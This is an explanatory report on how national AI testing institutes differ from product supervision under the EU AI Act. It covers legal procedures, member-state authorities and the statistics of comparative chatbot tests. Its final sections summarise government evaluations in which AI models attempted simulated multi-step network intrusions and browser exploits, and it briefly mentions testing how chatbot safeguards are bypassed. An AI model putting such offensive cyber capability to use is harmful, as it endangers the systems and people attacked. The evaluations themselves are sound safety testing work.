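# National public testing of AI alongside product supervision under the EU AI Act

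## The AI Act, its supervisors and public testing institutes

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. It treats AI largely as a product. A company that wants to sell certain kinds of AI in the EU must first show that they meet a list of requirements. Under product supervision, public authorities can then examine a particular system once it is on sale, decide whether it meets the Act, and order the company to correct it if it does not.

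Some member states are building a capacity for public testing alongside product supervision under the AI Act. In public testing, a state body tests AI to learn how it behaves, for instance what it can do, how often it fails and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. The body does not rule on whether anyone has complied with the law. A state-backed body that does public testing is a testing institute, though many call themselves AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. One of their methods is comparative testing, in which they run several systems or models through the same test under the same conditions.

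### What the Act covers

The Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models, and the division of work between Brussels and the national capitals largely follows that distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently, and developers can build it into many different systems. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines one such model, a large language model, with an interface, filters and standing instructions. The same model can also be part of a coding tool and a program that sorts job applications, and the three systems may behave quite differently.

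A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes. A software company that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and an employer that runs applications through the tool is a deployer. If the software company built the tool on another company's language model, it is still the tool's provider and is responsible for a product whose most important component it did not train.

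The Act bans some practices outright, including the sale or use of AI that scores people on their social behaviour and so causes them unjustified or disproportionate harm, or that builds face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act to ban AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. These two bans also cover image generators made for other purposes if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not installed adequate safeguards. It is hard to tell whether a given generator meets these conditions without trying it.

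High-risk AI systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. AI that is itself a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

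The transparency duties are lighter. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine and must mark AI-generated content as such. Deployers must disclose deep fakes.

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and pass information to the companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for systemic risk, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk that arises from these models' capabilities and can spread through the many products that contain them.

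### One product from design to supervision

A program that ranks job applicants by reading their CVs and predicting how well each would do the job is high-risk under the Act. Employment is an Annex III area. The Act exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never one that profiles people, and predicting an applicant's performance counts as profiling.

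The company's duties begin at the design stage. Under the amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company must run a risk management process for as long as the product exists. Its training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the program will rank. The program must keep automatic logs, and a human must be able to override or stop it. It must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company must test all this before sale, against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance.

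The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. The article on accuracy does not specify what error rate is too high for a CV ranker, or how to measure whether the program marks down older applicants. Harmonised standards should fill the gap, but those for high-risk AI are late. The European standardisation organisations write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal of the EU publishes the reference to a standard, a company that follows it receives a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume at the outset that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may also demonstrate conformity without following the standard. If no suitable standard is available, the Commission may under certain conditions write common specifications, which have the same effect.

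The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale, that a high-risk system meets the requirements. The company that makes the CV ranker checks its own quality management and technical documentation, without an outside inspector. The Act calls this route internal control, and it applies to every Annex III area except biometrics. A provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments. AI in a medical device goes through the assessment required by medical device law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. A large share of high-risk systems will therefore reach buyers without anyone outside the company having tested them.

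The company then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking also used on toys and kettles, enters the system in an EU database and starts selling it. It must keep the documentation for ten years and continue to collect information about the program in use. If the company learns that the program does not conform, it must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. The program needs a new assessment if a later change affects compliance and was not foreseen in the original assessment.

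The market surveillance authority, the national authority that supervises AI systems on the market under the Act, normally becomes involved only at this stage. It takes complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, and it can investigate, demand corrections and impose penalties.

### Who supervises what

Every member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the notified bodies. A state with several market surveillance authorities must pick one as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. General-purpose models are instead supervised for the whole Union by the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

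The Omnibus moved that boundary by also giving the AI Office exclusive charge of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Systems built on a provider's own model have exceptions, including AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide in certain fields. If the developer of a large language model sells a CV ranker built on that model, the AI Office supervises the ranker. The national authority still supervises a rival tool that an unrelated company builds on the same model, as well as any employer that uses either tool.

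The AI Office now supervises the best-known chatbots, because the companies that provide them also trained the models inside them. National supervisors mostly have no jurisdiction over these chatbots, even when their own country's testing institute studies them.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In the Omnibus, the legislators postponed both dates, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They left the older bans and the duties for general-purpose models in force. The transparency duties kept their general start date of August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

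| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for designating national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III |
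| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

Machinery no longer falls under this scheme. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the separate EU machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act also gives systems already on the market a generous grace period. If the CV ranker goes on sale before 2 December 2027, the high-risk requirements do not apply to it unless its provider significantly changes the design, and the company may keep selling the same version. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. When supervisors begin enforcing the requirements, many of the high-risk systems in use will therefore not yet have to meet them.

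### How far the member states have got

The 2025 study *Who Oversees AI in the EU* reported that most member states were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating authorities. In the most recent full count, dated 17 June 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Twelve had made partial progress, with a bill, an announcement or one authority in place, and six had designated no authority.

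Germany, France and the Netherlands were among the twelve. The German cabinet had adopted a bill in February 2026 that gives both roles to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy, but parliament had not yet passed it. The French bill divides the work among existing authorities, coordinated by the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate. The Dutch draft, published in April 2026, names ten sectoral authorities, with the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure coordinating them.

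Other counts differ, partly because they measure something else. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in March that the Commission's official list had single points of contact for only eight of the 27 member states. The list itself, published in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of those eight as awaiting final adoption. It omitted Denmark and Finland although both already had a national law in force, so it seems to be updated late. An undated post by the law firm CMS, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, says that every member state has complied, which is hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's table. CMS may be counting every sectoral regulator that a state has notified, whether or not national law has yet given it powers under the Act.

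### Where testing institutes came from

Testing institutes developed outside the AI Act. In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. At the time, nearly everything governments knew about a new model before its release came from the company that had made it. A group of governments and leading AI companies agreed at the summit that governments should have a part in testing new models before and after release. The British government turned a task force it had set up earlier that year into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute inside its federal standards agency. Testing a model before its release requires the developer's permission, known as pre-release access. Companies gave it voluntarily, and the British institute had no power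 to stop a release.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. They backed public institutes that do research, testing or guidance, and said they would work towards a network among them. The statement created no legal duties. France and Germany signed in their own names, while the Netherlands took part only through the EU. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were rather different bodies, since the British institute was a research organisation inside government while the EU sent the AI Office, which is also a regulator. In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

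The AI Act requires each member state to have a market surveillance authority, but not a testing institute. Providers must already test their own high-risk systems, notified bodies assess some of them, national authorities can investigate systems on the market, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It is not obvious what an institute with no power to make rulings could add to justify its cost.

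## How testing a technology differs from supervising a product

EU law calls product supervision "market surveillance". The AI Act takes its definition of the term from the general EU law on product checks, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which also covers toys, lifts and pressure equipment. The regulation defines market surveillance as everything the authorities do to ensure that products comply with the EU law on them and to protect the public interests behind that law. The AI Act applies the regulation to AI by treating every AI system the Act covers as a product.

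The Act does not define public testing, and none of its articles gives a national body the power to demand access for it. A testing institute that buys a product to test it does so as a customer. The Act does not cover research or testing on systems and models that are not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer and an institute may therefore examine an unreleased model together, and the Act will not apply to that work, though other EU law still does.

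### A supervision case, step by step

In the CV ranker example, a company built the product on another firm's language model and first sold it in early 2028, after the high-risk requirements began to apply. Several employers that use it have rejected a 58-year-old applicant, who suspects that it ranks older people lower. The Omnibus changed who handles some cases, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to the steps in Articles 74 and 79.

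The applicant complains to the market surveillance authority. Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints into account but does not require it to investigate them. The authority must choose its checks by risk, and the European Union's 2019 regulation lists the factors it should weigh, including the likely hazards, the company's past record, and information from consumers, other authorities and the media. The authority may also open a case on its own initiative. Providers must report serious incidents themselves, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU fundamental-rights law, so a provider that discovered unlawful age discrimination in its own ranker would probably have to report it.

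Under Article 79, once the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate that system against all the requirements of the Act. The authority may therefore find that logs are missing when the original complaint was about age.

The authority will usually start with the provider's documentation and the data sets used for training, validation and testing. Article 74 entitles it to both, through remote access where appropriate. For the ranker, it would want to know how many older people appear in the training data and whether the provider broke down its pre-sale tests by age. It may request only what is strictly necessary and must delete the data once it no longer needs them. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever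 is higher. The developer of the underlying language model may hold some of the relevant information. If the authority cannot get that information, it can ask the AI Office, which can enforce access and must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

Next, the authority can test the product. The 2019 regulation allows it to acquire samples under a cover identity and to inspect and reverse-engineer them, and the AI Act lets it do this remotely. To test a CV ranker, the authority could open a customer account in the name of an invented employer and submit test applications. It may also inspect the provider's premises unannounced.

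The authority can get the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. I expect few cases to get that far, because the code around a language model explains little about why the program ranks one applicant above another.

Before issuing an order, the authority must give the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it may hear the company afterwards, but must then review the order promptly. The authority must also state the exact grounds for the order and explain how the company can appeal. A test result that nobody can explain or repeat would be a weak ground, so these requirements affect how the authority collects evidence.

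If the ranker fails the evaluation, the authority must require the company to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days and must correct every copy it has supplied in the Union. That is little time to retrain and retest a ranker, and a small company may have to stop selling while it works on the fault. If the company does not act, the authority restricts or bans the product on its national market, withdraws it or recalls it.

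Software sold online is rarely used in only one country. Where the problem crosses a border, the authority tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and what action it has required. If it has had to impose a ban or other restriction itself, the other states have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must also take appropriate restrictive measures. If a state objects, the Commission must decide the matter within six months of the original notice. For banned practices, these periods are 30 and 60 days.

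The authority may also fine the company. For breaches of a provider's duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this lower limit to somewhat larger companies. When setting the amount, the authority considers, among other things, how many people the breach affected, how far the company cooperated and how the authority learned of the breach. Member states may also let their authorities recover the cost of testing from a company whose product does not comply.

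Under Article 82, if the authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the company to remove that risk. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, an equivalent procedure in the product law replaces the steps in Articles 79 to 83.

### Five points of comparison

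| | Product supervision | Public testing |
|---|---|---|
| What the body examines | One system from one provider, with its documents and data | A type of system or model, or one behaviour across several products |
| What starts the work | A complaint, an incident report, a risk-based check or another sign of trouble | A question the institute wants to answer |
| What it measures the result against | The requirements of the AI Act | Other systems, earlier versions or a benchmark of the institute's choosing |
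| How it gets access | By legal power, with fines for obstruction | By purchase, through public access or with the developer's consent |
| What follows in law | Orders, bans and fines, all open to challenge | Nothing directly |

A testing institute and a supervisor may have the same test result but judge it by different yardsticks. Suppose a test shows that a tool for ranking applicants scores older ones four points lower on average. The institute can report that the typical product shows a gap of one point. The supervisor has to decide whether four points breaches the Act, which sets no figure. It will look to the thresholds the provider set for itself, harmonised standards once they exist, and probably what comparable products achieve.

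Comparison with other products can inform that decision but cannot replace it. Under the European Union's 2019 regulation, the availability of less risky products is not a ground for finding that a product presents a serious risk. A ranker may be lawful even if it is the worst of twelve, or unlawful even if it is the best, if all twelve discriminate.

A supervisor has much broader powers of access than an institute, but can use them only for supervision. It can demand only strictly necessary data, so it could not require eleven other companies to hand over training data merely to find out how common a fault is. An institute can investigate any question it likes, but it can only ask companies for access.

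A test's purpose can also decide whether it is lawful. To find out whether an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a tester may have to try to make it do so. The recitals of the European Union's Omnibus say that the new ban should not prevent legitimate adversarial testing to assess a system's compliance with it, where national law provides a defence. A supervisor investigating a suspected breach fits that wording well. An institute that tests generators to learn how their safeguards fail, rather than to reach a ruling, fits it less clearly and would need to establish whether its tests are lawful under national criminal law before starting.

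An institute's results can hurt a company even though they have no legal force. A buyer who reads that one ranker penalises older applicants will probably choose another, and the vendor has no formal hearing or appeal, as it would against a supervisor's order. This is a reason to let vendors comment before publication, although the AI Act does not require it.

### One complaint and twelve products

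Suppose the supervisor takes up the applicant's complaint. It finds in the provider's files that few people over 55 appear in the training data and that the provider never broke down its pre-sale tests by age. Using its own test applications, the supervisor confirms that the program ranks older people lower than equally qualified younger ones. It now has a plausible cause for this behavior and can tie both to specific duties on training data and testing. It can order the provider to fix the fault.

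The supervisor does not know whether the fault is unusual. If employers replace this ranker with a competitor's, older applicants may be no better off, and the complaint alone gives the supervisor little basis for examining the competitor's files. The supervisor also cannot freely publish what it has learned. Supervisors must make public any information that matters for protecting users, but they must also respect trade secrets, so other companies may never learn the details of what went wrong in the training data.

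A testing institute investigates the same concern by writing pairs of applications with the same qualifications and relevant experience, differing only in the date of birth and the dates that follow from it. It submits every pair to twelve ranking products, for the same vacancies and with the same settings, and compares the scores. The number of pairs it needs depends on the statistical design. The test might find no detectable gap in four products, a small gap in seven, and a large gap in one.

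The institute learns things from this that no single supervision case could show. The fault is common but avoidable, since four vendors seem to have avoided it. If two products run on the same language model and only one has the gap, the cause probably lies in what its vendor added.

But the institute cannot see why the worst product behaves as it does, because it has no right to the training data, and it cannot require the vendor to change anything. Its result applies only to invented applications under standard settings, and the employers in the complaint may have configured the program differently. A vendor can also refuse to open an account for the institute. Vendors with something to hide have the most reason to refuse, so the twelve products tested may look better than the market as a whole.

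The institute can also cover more products than the national supervisor. If, for example, the grace period for older systems covers five of the twelve rankers, and two others fall to the AI Office because their vendors also developed the underlying model, the national supervisor can enforce the high-risk requirements on only the other five. The institute can test all twelve, and for several years its results may be the only public evidence on many products in daily use.

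The institute can pass information to the supervisor fairly easily. The 2019 regulation allows an authority to use any finding as evidence, whatever its format, so the institute's result on the worst ranker could be enough to start an evaluation. The supervisor would be wise to repeat the test itself, since it will have to defend the outcome against the company. But if the institute has promised its vendors anonymity and published the results under letter codes, the supervisor will not know which company to investigate.

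The law is stricter about the supervisor sharing information with the institute than the reverse. Article 78 of the Act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets, including source code. The supervisor could still suggest that the institute look at how ranking systems treat older applicants, without sharing anything from its files.

### Where the complaint would go in Germany and the Netherlands

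Germany's law on AI market surveillance and innovation (KI-MIG), which was still a bill in June, took effect on 29 July 2026. The law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the supervisor unless it names another authority. The agency also runs a central complaints office, so the rejected applicant does not need to know which authority is responsible. If the case belongs elsewhere, the office forwards it and tells the applicant where it has gone.

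There are quite a few other places for it to go:

- Authorities that already supervise products such as medical devices or toys also supervise the AI in them.
- BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises AI directly connected with regulated financial activity at the firms it oversees. A bank's credit-scoring program goes to BaFin, while its CV ranker presumably stays with the Bundesnetzagentur.
- The federal states choose the authorities that supervise AI used by their own public bodies, and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
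- An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur supervises high-risk AI in policing, migration, the courts and democratic processes. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents. They take no instructions from anyone and report to parliament every year.

The same CV ranker can thus have two German supervisors if a private employer and a state ministry both use it. The remedies also differ, because the KI-MIG allows no fines against public bodies. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects the federal tax administration of a breach in its handling of taxes, the agency needs the finance ministry's agreement before using its enforcement powers. If the two cannot agree by a deadline the agency sets, the case passes to the ministry.

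With so many authorities involved, few can afford their own AI specialists. The KI-MIG therefore sets up a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which advises the other authorities on complex decisions on request, recommends how to carry out checks, and works towards a common interpretation of the Act. The law does not create a testing institute, but supervisors may bring in outsiders to help with technical work. When a decision has effects beyond Germany, the supervisor notifies the Commission and the other member states through the federal institute for occupational safety. The government must evaluate the whole structure within 18 months and again within three years.

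The Dutch government described its plan in April 2026 in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). Under this plan, the complaint would go to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). The AP would oversee most of the Annex III areas, including employment, education, policing and migration, as well as most of the transparency duties and bans. The government reasons that these areas fit no existing sectoral supervisor well, and that giving each its own supervisor would mean building AI expertise many times over.

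Seven other authorities supervise AI in the fields they already oversee. Five are inspectorates that cover regulated products, and two of these also cover critical infrastructure. One of the five, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, is also the single point of contact. The financial markets authority and the central bank cover finance. The plan names two senior judicial officials to supervise AI in the courts, where supervision must not interfere with judicial independence.

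The government also wanted to keep AI supervision from being treated as part of data protection. The two are to be parallel tasks within the AP, and decisions on the AI Act will need the consent of a board member responsible for the Act. That seems sensible to me, since a system that ranks CVs can handle personal data lawfully and still rank people badly.

The plan depends on a Dutch implementing act, which was still out for public consultation when the government sent the letter. The supervisors were still working out the costs, and the government could not submit the bill to parliament until it had the money to cover them. It accepted that the act would probably come later than EU law requires. Until the Dutch act is in force, companies must obey whatever parts of the AI Act already apply, but the designated authorities will not have the formal task or the powers to enforce them.

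### Tests that are hard to classify

Several kinds of test resemble both state tasks. One is conformity assessment by a notified body, which is not itself either task. The body examines a single system against the requirements of the Act, as a supervisor would, but does so before sale, at the request of a provider who pays for it. If the product fails, the body can withhold the certificate but cannot order the product off the market. Supervisors must take due account of reports from accredited bodies, so a certificate counts in a later case but does not decide it.

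I would class regulatory sandboxes as help with compliance. In a sandbox, a supervisor helps companies while they are still developing a product. The Netherlands plans a single sandbox run jointly by all the supervisors. They will give legal and technical advice but no data or computing infrastructure, and they cannot suspend any rules. According to the Tweede Kamer letter, supervisors will also get a better view of new systems and of the problems developers run into. However, they will see only the companies that apply, and the purpose is to get each product ready for the market. The German sandbox has the same purpose, and it gives priority to universities, research institutions and their spin-offs if this eases the route to market.

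Article 77 brings testing and supervision closer together. It concerns authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which might suspect that the ranker breaks equality law. Since the Omnibus, these authorities get the documents they need through the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not settle the matter, they can make a reasoned request for a test, which the market surveillance authority must organise within a reasonable time and with their close involvement. It might well use matched applications, as a testing institute would, and it would not have to rule on the suspected breach, which falls under equality law. The test still belongs with supervision because it concerns one system and one suspected breach, and the authority that requested it can use the result in its own enforcement.

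Joint activities are the form of product supervision that looks most like comparative testing. Article 74(11) of the AI Act lets national supervisors, with or without the Commission, jointly examine a whole category of high-risk systems. They could, for example, put twelve CV-ranking systems through the same test. The European Union's 2019 regulation also allows them to involve other authorities and organisations that represent companies or users, provided that the arrangement does not distort competition and that they publish the agreement with the names of those taking part. However, the category must already have been found to present a serious risk in at least two member states, so joint activities under this article are of little use for discovering risks that nobody has yet established. In a later investigation, a supervisor may also use anything it learned from the joint activity.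 A vendor that lends its product for the comparison may therefore be supplying evidence against itself, which makes the joint activity a form of supervision even when the published result is only a table of scores.

The hardest case is a study that a supervisor carries out alone. The Bundesgesetzblatt text allows the Bundesnetzagentur to study and analyse AI as far as its tasks under the KI-MIG require. A study of age bias in CV-ranking systems would surely qualify, because it would help the agency decide which products to check. A study of how easily users can bypass chatbots' safeguards through prompting is more doubtful, because the AI Office supervises the best-known chatbots. The AI Act gives a supervisor an explicit power to explore only for general-purpose models. The AI Office may evaluate the most capable of them to investigate systemic risk, even without suspecting a breach.

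So the Bundesnetzagentur could buy the same twelve rankers as the institute, send them the same matched applications and get the same scores. The two bodies differ in whether they have to act on their findings. If the scores gave the agency sufficient reason to think that one of the rankers it supervises posed a risk to fundamental rights, Article 79 would oblige it to open an evaluation, and the ranker's vendor would be under investigation even if it had helped with the study. The institute would be free to publish the scores, run the test again or move on to another question.

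## How comparative testing is designed and what its results can show

Suppose a national testing institute wants to know whether chatbots answer questions about consumer rights correctly. A buyer might ask, for example, whether the shop still has to repair a washing machine that broke after fourteen months. EU law makes the seller liable for at least two years for defects present at delivery, but after the first year the buyer may have to prove that the defect was there. A chatbot that says the guarantee has run out is wrong, and one that promises a free repair is only partly right.

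### From the question to the scores

The institute needs a specific question to test, such as how often each of the most popular chatbots, in its free version and with its standard settings, correctly answers a question about consumer law in the national language. "Which chatbot is best?" is too vague. To answer the specific question, the institute has to test whole products in the way an ordinary person uses them. It would choose very different settings to find out what a model could do in expert hands.

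The institute then picks the chatbots, ideally by number of users, and fixes the list before it sees any results so that it can't later drop a product with inconvenient ones. For each chatbot it records the date, the type of subscription and the version. The version can be hard to establish because a provider can change the model, the filters or the standing instructions without changing the name on the screen. Testing the model directly through the developer's programming interface is more stable, but it leaves out parts of the product that consumers get.

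The institute could base its test questions on those people have asked consumer advice lines, sampled in proportion to how often each topic comes up. It could reword them so that they are unlikely to appear in the chatbots' training data. Two lawyers would independently write down what a correct answer must contain. If they disagree, the question probably needs rewriting.

The institute asks each question in a new conversation, so that earlier questions do not affect the answer, and turns web search either on for all the chatbots or off for all. For agents, AI programs that carry out a task in many steps using tools, it also has to decide which tools to allow and how much computing each attempt may consume. It usually limits computing by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

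A chatbot may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so the institute asks each question several times. Repetition shows how consistent the chatbot is. Asking 400 questions five times each produces 2,000 answers, but these still cover only 400 of the questions a consumer might ask.

If ten chatbots each answer 400 questions five times, they produce 20,000 answers. Ideally two people would mark each answer without knowing which chatbot wrote it, but at that volume the institute will probably use a language model as the marker and check a sample by hand. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a statistical framework for assessing such automated markers in 2025. If the marker gets 5% of answers wrong at random, a true gap of 5 points between two chatbots appears as 4.5. If it gives higher marks to long, confident answers, and one chatbot tends to write them,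 it can create a false gap that adding more questions will not correct.

A score of 88% is also hard to judge without knowing how people do on the same questions. The institute could give them to advisers at a consumer organisation, under a realistic time limit. If the advisers score 80%, the chatbots look rather good. Testers often estimate the human baseline because measuring it is expensive. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one AISI software-analysis task in under eleven minutes, and that AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours. Such an estimate indicates how hard the task is, but it can be made without anyone doing the task.

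### What a five-point gap means

One chatbot answers 352 of the 400 questions correctly, or 88%, and another answers 332, or 83%. A different set of 400 questions would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one set to the next:

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 400 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 400) ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from about 0.1 to 9.9 points. Because this range just excludes zero, the institute can report, by the usual convention, that the first chatbot is better. The result does not show whether the advantage is trivial or close to ten points.

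The 5-point gap between the two chatbots is no longer statistically significant if the institute tests ten chatbots, compares every pair and corrects for the number of comparisons. Ten chatbots form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, each pair would still have a 5% chance of showing a "significant" gap, so the institute should expect about two false findings. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, which leaves about 0.11% for each pair. A gap must then exceed 3.26 standard errors, or about 8 points in this test, to count as significant.

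To support a finding of a 5-point gap under that rule, the institute would need about 1,050 questions per chatbot. That is enough only if the larger test again shows a gap of at least 5 points. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, the test will show a smaller gap about half the time. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 5-point gap, the institute would need roughly 1,660 questions per chatbot.

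The institute could get a firm result with fewer questions, for example by deciding in advance to compare each chatbot only with the market leader. With only nine comparisons to make, about 760 questions would be enough for the gap to be statistically significant.

The institute should also account for the fact that all the chatbots answered the same questions. The formula above treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but chatbots tend to fail on the same hard questions. Suppose only the first chatbot was right on 30 of the 400 questions, only the second was right on 10, and they were both right or both wrong on the other 360. The gap is still 5 points, but the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. About 415 questions would then be enough for a 5-point gap to pass the Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs. The number of questions needed depends on how much the chatbots' mistakes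 overlap, so the institute needs a pilot test to estimate the overlap first.

Tests of agents rarely have hundreds of tasks, because a single attempt can take many hours. AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved, which is better evidence of improvement.

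### Comment, publication and retesting

Before publishing, the institute sends each provider its own results and the reasons for the marks. The provider may find a mistake, such as a reference answer that is outdated because the law has changed. If the institute accepts the objection, it has to re-mark that question for all ten chatbots. The institute should not send the full set of questions, since the provider could train the next version of its chatbot on them. A short deadline and a promise to print the provider's reply seem fair to both sides, provided that no provider can veto publication.

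The institute then publishes the scores with their uncertainty intervals, along with the dates, versions, settings and a sample of the questions. It would be more honest to group chatbots whose scores are too close to distinguish than to rank them from first to tenth, which would suggest an order that the data do not support.

The scores will go out of date within months. After an update, the institute retests the chatbot using some of the same unpublished questions and new ones of similar difficulty. If the chatbot improves on the old questions but not on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

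### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting aids

Shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority published a test comparing four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters with parties (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA at the top in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gave the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

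The 56% is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of voters in the test. Both parties were polling well, so they should come top fairly often among typical voters. If the test instead used equal numbers of supporters of, say, fifteen parties, these two should come top only about 13% of the time. The parties that hardly appeared provide better evidence. The University of Amsterdam (2025) noted that BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK were practically invisible even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. The right answer is clear in those cases, and the chatbots missed it so consistently that a slightly larger sample would hardly change the conclusion.

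According to The Jakarta Post (2025), the authority said the chatbots were not deliberately biased and that the fault lay in how they work. The comparison supports the finding that the advice was skewed, but it provides much less evidence about the cause, which could lie in the training data, in web search or in the way a chatbot handles a list of political views. The test covers only the versions available that autumn, so the authority would have to repeat it before the next election. The authority's half-yearly review, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), calls for investment in test facilities, mainly to deal with systemic risks from AI.

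### American comparisons of Chinese and American models

The American testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), regularly compares Chinese models with American ones. Its newest comparison covered here is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), done jointly with the British institute. The two institutes published their results in July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

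They first gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and measured how far it got towards exploiting each one. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in this field, meaning one that anyone can download and run. If these were plain pass rates on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of this 8-point gap would be about 10 points. The comparison is somewhat firmer than that because both models attempted the same tasks and seem to have received credit for partial progress, but it is still close. The leading models were much more clearly ahead. They gained full control of the target program in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

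In the second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had faced. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Counting steps gives more information from ten attempts than counting successes. The institutes called the results preliminary, partly because the way they had to host Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run.

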